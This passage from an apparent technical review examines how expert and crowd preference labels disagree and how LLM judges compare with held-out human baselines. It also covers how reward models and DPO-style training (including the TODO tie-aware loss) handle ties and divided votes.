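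The four verdicts could provide a simpler check. When they split two against two, both experts would be on the same side in a third of cases by chance alone. A larger share would be evidence that the pools differ. *Whose Gold?* doesn't report this share.

The disagreement rate hardly changed with the difference in quality between the two models. It was 48.1% for the most closely matched third of pairs and 51.4% for the most widely separated third. In the GDPval and MT-Bench results, by contrast, agreement rose as the gap widened. But the paper grouped pairs by the models' overall quality, and a strong model can give a weak answer to a particular question.

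### Breaking a split vote

On most MultiPref pairs, the experts, the crowdworkers or both are split, so researchers who want a label from each pool for every pair need a rule for resolving splits. Suppose one expert prefers answer A and the other calls a tie, while one crowdworker prefers answer B and the other calls a tie. Under a rule that ranks A over B and B over a tie, the experts' label is A and the crowdworkers' is B, so the two pools seem to prefer opposite answers. If every split counts as a tie, both labels are ties and the pools agree.

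*Whose Gold?* applies several rules to the whole dataset:

| Rule for a split pool | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the pair | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Choose A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

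The share of pairs on which the two pools name opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, even though the experts' verdicts are the same throughout. When every split counts as a tie, the pools can name opposite winners only if both are unanimous. They name opposite winners on about 265 pairs, which is 9.2% of the 2,885 unanimous pairs and 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs.

Verdicts for B outnumber verdicts for A by 1.78 to 1, so a rule that favours A overturns many verdicts for B. *Whose Gold?* attributes the one change in the ranking to this imbalance, since the opposite rule, which favours B, leaves the ranking unchanged. When researchers assign answers to A and B at random, they have no reason to favour either position. Calling a split a tie treats the positions equally, but it hides the experts' opposing preferences.

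### Why the ranking stayed the same

Expert and crowd labels ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order, and the labels from the two groups on MT-Bench also agreed on the ranking of its models. When *Whose Gold?* averaged the labels into win rates, the disagreements between groups mostly cancelled because they helped a model on some pairs and hurt it on others. On MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

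If each model appears in a third of the comparisons, chance alone would produce shifts of about one point. The observed shifts are larger, which is some evidence that experts and crowdworkers favour different models.

Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps in the ranking, from first to last, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, so the ranking's stability was partly luck. When the researcher drew new samples of pairs from the data and recalculated both rankings, at least one model moved 28% of the time.

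A longer ranking would probably be less stable. *Whose Gold?* estimates what would happen if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | Over 99.9% |

The estimate assumes that the shifts follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, are just as large in a longer ranking, and are independent from one model to the next. The last assumption could easily fail. If crowdworkers like long answers more than experts do, all the models that write long answers will rise together.

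The paper cites as support for its formula that it gives 28% for six models, the same as the resampled data. But the formula gives 28% only if the models are evenly spaced. With the real gaps, the pair separated by 0.8 points is 38% likely to swap, and the formula gives about 62% for at least one change. The match may be a coincidence, so there is little reason to trust the exact percentages for longer rankings.

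The general conclusion is still reasonable, because fitting more models into the same range brings them closer together. But many of the resulting changes in rank would matter little, because they include swaps between models one point apart, and few users would notice that difference.

### Language models sided with the crowd

*Whose Gold?* also had three openly available models judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, showing each pair in both orders. On the pairs where a model's verdict didn't depend on the order, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' label than with the experts':

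| LLM judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

The differences are about 4 to 7 points, and all of their 95% intervals exclude zero. A developer who reports how often a judge "agrees with humans" could therefore get a higher figure by hiring crowdworkers.

The cause is unknown. The researcher first suspected random noise in the labels, but the difference was smallest for the most consistent judges, for whom noise should have made it largest. The cause may instead be that developers trained these models largely on crowdworkers' preferences, but the researcher could not test this without knowing what the training data contained.

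### The case for a single label

Majority labels can still be good enough for comparing models on average. Suppose model X gives the better answer on 55% of pairs and Y on 45%. If voting gets a random 10% of the labels wrong, X's measured win rate falls only to 54%, because its wrongly recorded wins offset most of its wrongly recorded losses.

But the errors have to be about equally likely to favour either model. If Y writes longer answers and voters mistakenly prefer length in 10% of the pairs that X should have won, X's win rate falls from 55% to 49.5% and Y comes out ahead. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the voters keep making the same mistake.

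An organisation sometimes has to act even when its experts disagree, as when a hospital can show patients only one leaflet. In the 45/20/35 population, choosing A gives 35% of physicians the answer they like less, compared with 45% for B. That is a sensible reason to choose A, whether or not A is correct.

Voting also takes little effort, and *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build labelled datasets, calls it a strong baseline compared with more complex ways of combining labels. But the survey warns that voting can override valid minority views.

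### Adjudication and discussion

Researchers can use adjudication, where another expert examines each dispute, instead of counting votes. This has an advantage when one judge has found an error, because the adjudicator can check it. An adjudicator can also record what the dispute was about.

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes such a process for 500 items about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The experts agreed directly on 65.2% of the items. Adjudication settled another 28.6% (143 items), and the researchers excluded the rest. Among the adjudicated items, the experts' responses were interchangeable or equivalent in 39.2%, the difference was clinically insignificant in 36.4%, and only 8.4% (about 12 items) involved a clinically significant disagreement.

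So about three-quarters of these disputes didn't matter much for the patient, and labeling one expert right would have exaggerated the disagreement. However, the experts were responding to items about medical records, not choosing between two long answers, where differences in style and completeness would probably cause more trouble.

Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts independently rule on 114 of their sections. The experts agreed on 81%, but they found errors in almost every section, so chance would have produced about 80% agreement. In 12% of their judgments, they said they needed to do more research. Pairs of professional fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence, agreed on 67% of a different set. The adjudicators saw only sections that somebody had reason to question, so agreement might be higher on ordinary ones. An adjudicated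 label is more trustworthy when the adjudicator has checked a source than when the adjudicator only adds a third opinion.

Judges can also discuss their disagreement. Discussion makes their verdicts less independent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it usually makes each judge more competent, because people share what they know. The physician who spotted a dangerous dose can point it out to the other two. But discussion can spread a mistake, particularly when a confident person speaks first, so it makes sense to collect independent verdicts before judges talk.

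The decisions experts reach through discussion seem hard to predict from their first labels alone. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), two experts reached a consensus on 336 utterances that they had initially labelled differently. When language models were given the experts' original labels and simulated the debate, they reached the same decision only about half the time. The experts may have relied on knowledge that the models lacked, or the outcome may have depended on which expert was more persuasive or less willing to give way.

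When a procedure requires consensus, its results don't show whether people were convinced or gave up. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) designed a procedure without that requirement in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Crowdworkers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a text expressed a particular relationship. After two rounds of written discussion, each person privately chose one of the original labels or marked the case "irresolvable".

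Discussion could improve accuracy, but it didn't settle every case. The outcome depended on how strongly and why the group disagreed at first, and on how much and how well its members discussed the case. The participants were crowdworkers classifying short texts, and experts didn't discuss which of two assistant answers was better in any of these studies. Physicians discussing the surgery pair could mark the choice between clarity and completeness as irresolvable instead of voting on it.

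## Does agreement with the majority show that an LLM judge is as good as an expert?

Agreement with the majority does not by itself show that an LLM judge is as good as an expert. Researchers often argue that an LLM judge can stand in for people because it matches the majority of human judges more often than two people match each other. But a majority label is easier to match than one person's verdict, because pooling several verdicts cancels some of the individual judges' errors and quirks. An LLM judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate while being worse than a typical expert.

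### Why a majority is easier to match than a person

Suppose that in every pair, 65% of experts prefer one answer, the favourite, and 35% prefer the other, and that nobody may call a tie. Two experts agree if both choose the favourite or both choose the other answer:

0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5%

An LLM judge that always names the favourite matches the majority of three experts whenever at least two of them choose it:

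0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72%

The judge's apparent lead of more than 17 points over the experts has two sources. About seven points come from scoring it against a majority, since it would match any single expert only 65% of the time. The rest come from consistency, since the judge always picks the favourite, while each expert departs from it 35% of the time.

Even a judge that names the favourite less often than a typical expert can beat 54.5%. The last column of this table shows one that names it on 62% of pairs:

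| Experts in the majority vote | Judge that always names the favourite | One more expert | Judge that names it on 62% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.8% | 56.5% | 55.2% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| 11 | 85.1% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% | 62% |

The weaker judge scores above 54.5% in every row, but never higher than an additional expert measured against the same majority. That expert's score is a held-out human baseline, which is the agreement of one human judge with the pooled label of the remaining human judges. This baseline is the fair comparison for an LLM judge's score.

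The baseline is more useful for showing that a judge is weak than for showing that it is strong. With a panel of three, the judge that always names the favourite beats the baseline by 15 points, but the significance of that lead depends on why the experts disagreed. If the 35% who preferred the other answer missed a dangerous dose, the judge is more reliable than a typical expert. If they cared more about clarity, the judge has only predicted which priority is more common among experts. The judge may also have chosen the favourite for a poor reason, such as its greater length.

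Some of an LLM judge's advantage probably comes from consistency. When Casu and colleagues gave the model DiffusionGemma the same comparisons twice, its verdicts matched 97% of the time. The ChatGPT users who judged answers again after three days repeated their choice on only 68% of pairs. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the material was different.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people recruited online to choose the more persuasive of two AI-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while GPT-5-mini matched the majority 72.0% of the time. These figures are almost the same as those in the calculation, but only by coincidence, because each of the 50 pairs of arguments had about 58 votes rather than three.

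With so many votes, one person could match the majority at most about 67% of the time, which would happen if every pair split people about 67 to 33. If some pairs were easier than others, the figure would be lower for the same 56% agreement between two people. GPT-5-mini's lead over one person is therefore between 5 and 16 points. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for its 72% agreement with the majority runs from about 58% to 83%.

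Bamberger and colleagues also ran a fairer test, and the result favoured the model. They left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the model each aligned with the remaining people. GPT-5-mini did at least as well as the excluded person 84.1% of the time. Matching the majority is close to the goal for this task, because a persuasive argument is one that persuades people. But a schedule of blood tests can be unsafe even if most physicians prefer it.

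### Holding out one human rater

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) applied held-out baselines to three existing software engineering benchmarks. These contained 1,163 code summaries with three human raters each, 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why) with six each, and 124 code samples with nine each. The raters included volunteers and computer science students, so they were experts only in a loose sense. They rated items on five-point scales instead of comparing pairs, so the data contain no tie labels.

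For each benchmark, the researchers took the LLM judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They compared its ratings with the median human rating. They then held out each human rater in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. All the figures are Krippendorff's alpha for ordered labels:

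| What people rated | Between people | Held-out person against the rest | LLM judge against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
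| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The LLM judge falls below the held-out person in every row. In two rows, the usual comparison would have given the opposite impression. GPT-4 agrees with the median about why the code changed (0.75) more than people agree with each other (0.69), and Mistral Large does the same on readability (0.28 against 0.23). In these rows, GPT-4 is only 0.03 below the held-out person, and Mistral Large's shortfall could be due to chance.

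The researchers also treated the LLM judge as one more rater and compared it with each person separately, without pooling labels. People again agreed with each other more than with the judge on all nine measures, and only the difference on readability could plausibly be due to chance.

Because these results are based on ratings, they may make LLM judges look worse than comparisons of pairs would. A judge that rates every answer one point lower than people do would agree less with their ratings but still prefer the same answers. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) found something similar in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, which tested 12 openly available models as judges of replies to hateful messages. Qwen 2.5 72B's coherence scores barely agreed with those of experts (a weighted kappa of 0.17), but kappa rose to 0.35 when the researchers converted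 both sets of scores into verdicts on pairs. The two kappas use different weights, so only part of the rise may be real.

He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with two methods that combine several judgments from a smaller model. None consistently outperformed the original judges, and each agreed more closely with the median than they did on at most four of the nine measures. On readability, the three large models scored only 0.17 to 0.19. The two combined methods scored 0.52 and 0.46, above the baseline of 0.40, but not by enough to rule out chance in the main analysis. Newer models have since replaced the three large ones, which may therefore not represent today's best judges.

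### Why disputed items flatter LLM judges

LLM judges often seem to do best, compared with people, on items people disagree about. The way researchers select those items can produce this result. Suppose they select the answer pairs on which three experts split two to one. Only one of the three possible pairings of experts agrees, so the experts' agreement with each other is 33% however skilled they are. A judge that chooses at random matches the majority 50% of the time, so it appears to beat the experts.

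He and colleagues checked for this effect by holding out a person and, for commit messages, by also dividing the six raters into two groups of three. They used one group's ratings to find the disputed messages and the other's to calculate the human baseline, and repeated this for all 20 possible choices of the first group. On disputed messages, GPT-4 had a large apparent lead in judging how well the message explains the change, with an alpha of 0.63 against 0.40 between people. Holding out a person reduced the lead to 0.06, and separating the groups reduced it to 0.03. GPT-4 still agreed with individual raters slightly more than they agreed with each other.

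The code summaries had only three raters, so the researchers put a person in the LLM judge's place. They held out one rater, counted a summary as disputed if the other two disagreed, and measured how far the held-out rater seemed to outperform those two. On summary content, the held-out rater's apparent lead was 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage on disputed summaries is therefore no evidence that it judges them better than people do.

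The paper proposes a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that sets random rating at 0 and agreement between people at 1. It gives an item more weight when people's ratings are much closer to each other than random ratings would be. If all five ratings are equally common overall, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has no weight. The score is useful for ranking judges on clear cases, but it omits the most disputed ones. A judge can also score above 1 on an item without having better insight than people. If people give ratings of 4, 4 and 3, a judge that gives a 4 is closer to them on average than they are to each other.

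### Judges with no human baseline

Low agreement between a model and human annotators is also hard to interpret if we don't know how often the annotators agree with each other. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 students and researchers compare chatbot answers that contained the same advertisement in different places. The annotators could choose A, B or a tie. Eight leading models matched their verdicts only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The dataset has one human verdict for each question about each pair, so it can't be used to measure how often a second person would have matched the first.

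The study's other results are stronger evidence against the models. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, even the most consistent model changed its verdict on 24% of comparisons. The models' average preferences also differed from people's. People preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer and a labelled one after the end, while nearly every model preferred the end in both cases. A small model trained on the human verdicts matched people more often than any of the eight larger models did, so the verdicts contained a pattern that those models had missed.

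Agreement among LLM judges can't replace a human baseline. In the study of replies to hateful messages, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other when they compared replies for coherence, but OLMo's kappa with the experts was 0.21. Alali and colleagues found that no model exceeded 0.25 with the experts when judging pairs directly. The experts had rated the replies but never compared them, and about half of their labels for these pairs were ties that the researchers derived from equal ratings. Still, the models agreed with each other on judgments that the experts' ratings didn't support.

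A human baseline also depends on whose judgments it uses, because LLM judges can agree with crowdworkers more often than with experts, as three did on MultiPref.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

Scoring a judge against the majority label can count a verdict as wrong even when most experts would accept it. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask both people and LLM judges to mark every label that could reasonably apply. They calculate the share of people who accept each label, then measure how far the judge's answers are from those shares. A judge can't score well by accepting every label, because its answers would then be far from those of people who accept only one.

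Suppose that 20 of 100 physicians would accept only answer A as the better one, 40 would accept only B, and 40 would accept either. Then 60 physicians accept A and 80 accept B. If they are all forced to choose, perhaps 36 of the 40 who would accept either pick A because it is easier to read. A then wins 56 to 44 and becomes the majority label. An LLM judge that would accept either answer but picks B when forced to choose is marked wrong. A judge that would accept only A is marked right, although 80 of the 100 physicians would accept B.

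In tests of eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, forced choice sometimes selected a much worse judge than using all the labels people found reasonable. The largest gap was on the toxicity task, where forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first, but Mistral Small was the best judge on the full sets of labels. Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's.

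Guerdan and colleagues say that people and models resolve doubtful cases differently when they have to choose, and argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to handle them. For example, a moderator may want to remove any comment that is toxic under one reasonable reading. The 30% loss is the largest they report, not a typical one. Judging whether a comment is toxic is also very different from comparing two long medical answers, but the same problem could easily arise there, because each answer is often strong where the other is weak.

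### Do LLM judges call ties when people do?

An LLM judge that agrees with experts about winners may still differ from them about ties. Its tie rate can be much higher or lower than people's, depending on how researchers ask:

| Study and format | People's tie rate | LLM judges' tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues: direct comparison, ties for near-identical answers | 20.5%, plus 11.4% "both bad" | 4.25% |
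| Casu and colleagues: separate scores, ties when equal | 23% | 22% to 42% |
| Casu and colleagues: direct comparison, no tie offered | Not measured | 0.01% |

The 4.25% comes from *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 pairs of answers from Search Arena, a website where members of the public compare models that search the web by voting on answers to their own questions. Part of the difference in tie rates may come from the instructions, which told GPT-4.1 to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information.

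The published counts also show that GPT-4.1 called ties more often when users had not named a winner, but still rarely. It called a tie on about 9% of the pairs that users had called tied or both bad, compared with about 2% of those where users had named a winner. Where users did name a winner, it chose the same one about 66% of the time and the opposite one about 32% of the time.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues compared these verdicts with those of a method that calls more ties. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain, then checked which ones each answer included, and a close score counted as a tie. This method chose the user's winner less often (54%), but it also chose the opposite answer less often (24%). It agrees with users slightly more than the direct verdicts do when ties are left out (70% against 68%), but much less when ties count as errors. Readers who saw only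 one of these measures could prefer the wrong method for their purpose.

By contrast, five of the six judges tested by Casu and colleagues called ties more often than the annotators did. Each model scored the two answers separately from 1 to 10, and equal scores counted as a tie. When the same models made direct comparisons on other material, with no tie option, they returned only 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts. An LLM judge's tie rate therefore depends partly on the format, and a low rate is poor evidence that the model is good at telling answers apart.

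This study also makes one of the fairer comparisons between models and people, because it scores every judge against individual annotators rather than a majority, using linearly weighted kappa. The five annotators, each scored the same way against the other four, ranged from 0.299 to 0.407 and averaged 0.341. The best judge, DiffusionGemma, scored 0.316, which is within the human range but slightly below the human average. Two other judges scored about 0.30, and the remaining three scored between 0.21 and 0.27.

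With only 120 pairs, the differences between the best judges could be due to chance. The annotators were volunteers, so a model that performs like one of them may not be as good as a physician or lawyer. When a judge and an annotator both named a winner, they agreed 69% to 75% of the time, about as often as two annotators did. Ties account for much of the remaining difference between the models and the annotators.

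### Equal agreement can hide errors on easy pairs

Two LLM judges can have the same agreement rate but make different mistakes. Suppose a test has 50 easy pairs, in which one answer is clearly better, and 50 close pairs. One judge gets 2 easy pairs and 23 close pairs wrong, and another gets 15 easy pairs and 10 close pairs wrong. Both agree with the majority label 75% of the time, but the second judge is much more dangerous if the easy pairs include answers that recommend a harmful dose.

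Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why easy pairs matter more for rankings. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores Δ higher than the other is e^Δ times as likely to win as to lose. If Δ is 0.1, this ratio is only 1.1, so a verdict for the lower-scoring answer is hardly surprising. If Δ is 3, the ratio is 20, and such a verdict is strong evidence of a mistake. Exact-match agreement counts both verdicts as equal errors.

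The researchers simulated LLM judges that each agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time but made their errors on different pairs. The more of a judge's errors fell on pairs with a large gap, the less its ranking resembled the human one, even though it made correspondingly fewer errors on close pairs.

They then had six small models compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays. Teachers had ranked the 200 texts by how easy they were to understand, and the 200 essays had human scores. Each model judged every pair in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text both times on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. But the two models' rankings were about equally close to the teachers', with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma was much more consistent on pairs with a large gap, and those pairs were enough to recover much of the ranking.

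Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, a model's consistency on pairs with a large gap correlated strongly (0.90) with the accuracy of its ranking. For pairs with a small gap, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Twelve data points is a small sample, and neither dataset contains assistant answers. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs will matter more as models improve, because a leaderboard of the best models consists mostly of close comparisons.

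The software engineering judges also fell furthest short on clear cases. When all three raters gave a code summary the same score for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha against that score was only 0.63 in Java and 0.68 in Python. Selecting unanimous items guarantees perfect agreement among the raters, just as selecting disputed items lowers it. But when He and colleagues held out one person and used only the other raters to identify clear commit messages, GPT-4 still agreed with those raters significantly less than the held-out person did.

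### Where LLM judges do track human consensus

LLM judges can be good enough for ranking models or texts even if they are unreliable on individual pairs. The six small models Brocai and Becker tested all produced rankings that correlated with the human ones at 0.67 to 0.83. When a judge compares each text with many others, its random errors partly cancel, though its consistent biases don't. Some of those biases still have little effect on a ranking because they affect all the texts in much the same way.

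LLM judges also do better when answers differ clearly, as on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and people agreed on nearly every decisive comparison between chatbots of very different strength. GPT-4 came within 0.03 of the held-out baseline in judging whether a commit message explains the reason for a change. CodeVisionary, one of the combined methods, roughly matched the baseline for the conciseness of code summaries but scored far below people on fluency, so a good result on one quality doesn't justify using a judge for another. He and colleagues recommend claiming that judges can replace people only for the tasks, qualities and levels of consensus that researchers have tested, and keeping people for disputed items.

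For physicians' comparisons, this would mean holding out each physician in turn and scoring both that physician and the LLM judge against the remaining physicians, with the same tie option. Researchers would report results separately for clear and disputed pairs, and use different physicians to decide which pairs are disputed. They would also need some pairs with errors that a specialist has confirmed, because agreement with colleagues can't reveal a mistake they all share.

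On such pairs, an LLM judge's correct verdicts could lower its agreement with the majority. In the study of medical chatbot answers, for example, scoring GPT-5 by its agreement with the annotators' majority would have penalised it for flagging errors that no annotator had noticed but medical experts later confirmed.

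## What is lost by training on majority labels, and what can replace them?

A majority label records which answer won the vote but not the margin. A reward model trained on such labels therefore can't learn from them which preferences are nearly universal and which are narrow, and its training data often leaves out tied pairs. Developers can instead train on every individual verdict, keep the ties, or use signs of how strong each preference was. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on everyday requests, so there is little evidence on how well they work for long professional answers.

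### How different votes become one training example

Suppose three physicians vote on each of five pairs:

| Votes | Majority label | Usual training example | Vote shares (A, tie, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A | A beats B | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| A, A, B | A | A beats B | 67%, 0%, 33% |
| A, A, tie | A | A beats B | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| A, tie, tie | Tie | None | 33%, 67%, 0% |
| A, tie, B | None | None | 33%, 33%, 33% |

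The first three pairs become the same example. The last two usually disappear, because the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie. For each remaining pair, training adjusts the scores r_A and r_B to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ gives the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, which is 73% if A leads by one point. Training on the label "A beats B" always raises the lead, whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Training on the three votes separately would still raise a one-point lead if the vote was 3–0, but would lower it if the vote was 2–1, because 73% is more than two-thirds. The lead that best fits a 2–1 vote is ln 2, or about 0.69 points.

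Some datasets turn ties into wins instead of dropping them. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a popular version of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers. GPT-4 gave 8.5 to each of two answers about the career of Ninette de Valois, which both describe her as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. The dataset still marks one as preferred, so a model trained on it learns to favour one of two equally good answers.

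### What reward models do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training on every individual label would preserve the difference between a narrow vote and a unanimous one. They trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either majority labels or all the individual labels. They then measured each model's confidence on held-out pairs, defined as the probability it gave to the answer it scored higher. The minimum is 0.5, which means the two scores are equal.

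| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed ties | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging pairs | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly diverging pairs | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

In agreed preferences, no judge chose the answer the majority rejected, though some may have called a tie. In agreed ties, most judges called a tie. In strongly diverging pairs, each answer had at least one judge who significantly preferred it.

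The model trained on majority labels was as confident on MultiPref pairs where judges' preferences diverged as on pairs where they agreed which answer was better. It was less confident on agreed ties, but it still gave one answer a probability of 0.66, or odds of about two to one, when most judges had called the two answers equal.

Training on all labels lowered the MultiPref model's confidence by similar amounts on diverging and agreed pairs, so the model still didn't distinguish between them. It also didn't improve accuracy. The model trained on all labels scored the judge's chosen answer higher 64.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on majority labels.

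Part of the problem is probably that a single lead can't show whether physicians are divided. The best lead is zero both when every physician thinks two answers are nearly equal and when half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. The model may also have learned to give large leads when answers differ in ways people will argue about, such as when one is very long and the other very short.

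Replacing human voters with an LLM judge doesn't recover the lost information. Zhang and colleagues tested an LLM judge on the same groups of pairs from MultiPref. It picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of agreed preferences, and 42.6% of agreed ties.

Zhang and colleagues worry that an assistant trained on such rewards will learn to serve one group of users whenever preferences diverge. The inference is reasonable, but these results come from the reward models, and the researchers did not measure how much an assistant's answers would change.

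### Giving each answer a range of rewards

To represent disagreement, Zhang and colleagues built a distributional reward model, which predicts a bell curve of rewards for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation s, instead of a single reward. A large s means people will value the answer very differently.

The difference between the two answers' rewards then has a bell curve of its own, which the researchers divide into verdicts. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B below zero. In this example, both pairs have an average difference of zero, but the spread differs:

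| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% | 17.5% | 22.7% |

A Bradley–Terry model would give A a 50% chance in both rows, while the distributional model predicts a likely tie in the first and a sharp dispute in the second. Training fits the predicted percentages as closely as possible to the judges' verdicts, including ties. It also treats the two rewards as positively correlated, more strongly when more judges called a tie, because people usually give similar answers similar scores.

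Zhang and colleagues then tested how well each model could distinguish pairs with strongly diverging preferences from agreed pairs. They measured this by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For the ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two answers' scores as a sign of division, while for the distributional model they looked for a gap that was small relative to the spreads of the two answers' scores.

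| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Distributional, mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distributional, shares of each score from 1 to 5 | No scores | No scores | 65.9% | 0.648 |

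On MultiPref, the distributional model's AUROC was 0.16 higher than the majority-trained model's, and its accuracy was the same. The ordinary models had AUROCs slightly below 0.5 because the gaps between their scores for the two answers were at least as large on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs they agreed on.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. Given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the model scores the agreed pair as more likely to diverge about 38% of the time. If the test used the 74 strongly diverging and 127 agreed pairs in the held-out data, the 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.70. A developer who removed every pair this model flagged would lose many agreed pairs and keep many diverging ones.

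The method may be more useful for choosing which requests a person should look at. Zhang and colleagues used the last model in the table to find the requests in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, that produced the most divisive answers. They read the top 50 and found that in 21, one answer complied and another refused, while 8 other requests were underspecified.

### Training that keeps ties

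A distributional model needs several verdicts per pair, but a developer with only one label per pair can still keep the ties. Guo and colleagues do this with the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley–Terry model, which is the Rao–Kupper model with the threshold θ written as e^α. Here α is the lead in score at which an answer has a 50% chance of winning.

They apply it to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's reward from the assistant's own probabilities, as β × log(p/p₀), where p is the probability that the assistant now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability that it gave the answer at the start of training, and β is a constant. If d is A's reward minus B's, DPO's loss for a pair that A won is −log σ(d).

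The new method, Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization (TODO), has one loss for wins and another for ties:

A preferred: −log σ(d − α)

Tie: −log [(e^(2α) − 1) / ((1 + e^(d+α)) × (1 + e^(−d+α)))]

For a pair that A won, the assistant has to favour A by a wider margin than under DPO to reach the same loss. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. If A's reward is higher, training makes A less likely and B more likely until the rewards are equal. DPO has no separate loss for ties, so if a dataset arbitrarily marks A as the winner of a tied pair, DPO keeps increasing A's lead even when the two rewards start equal.

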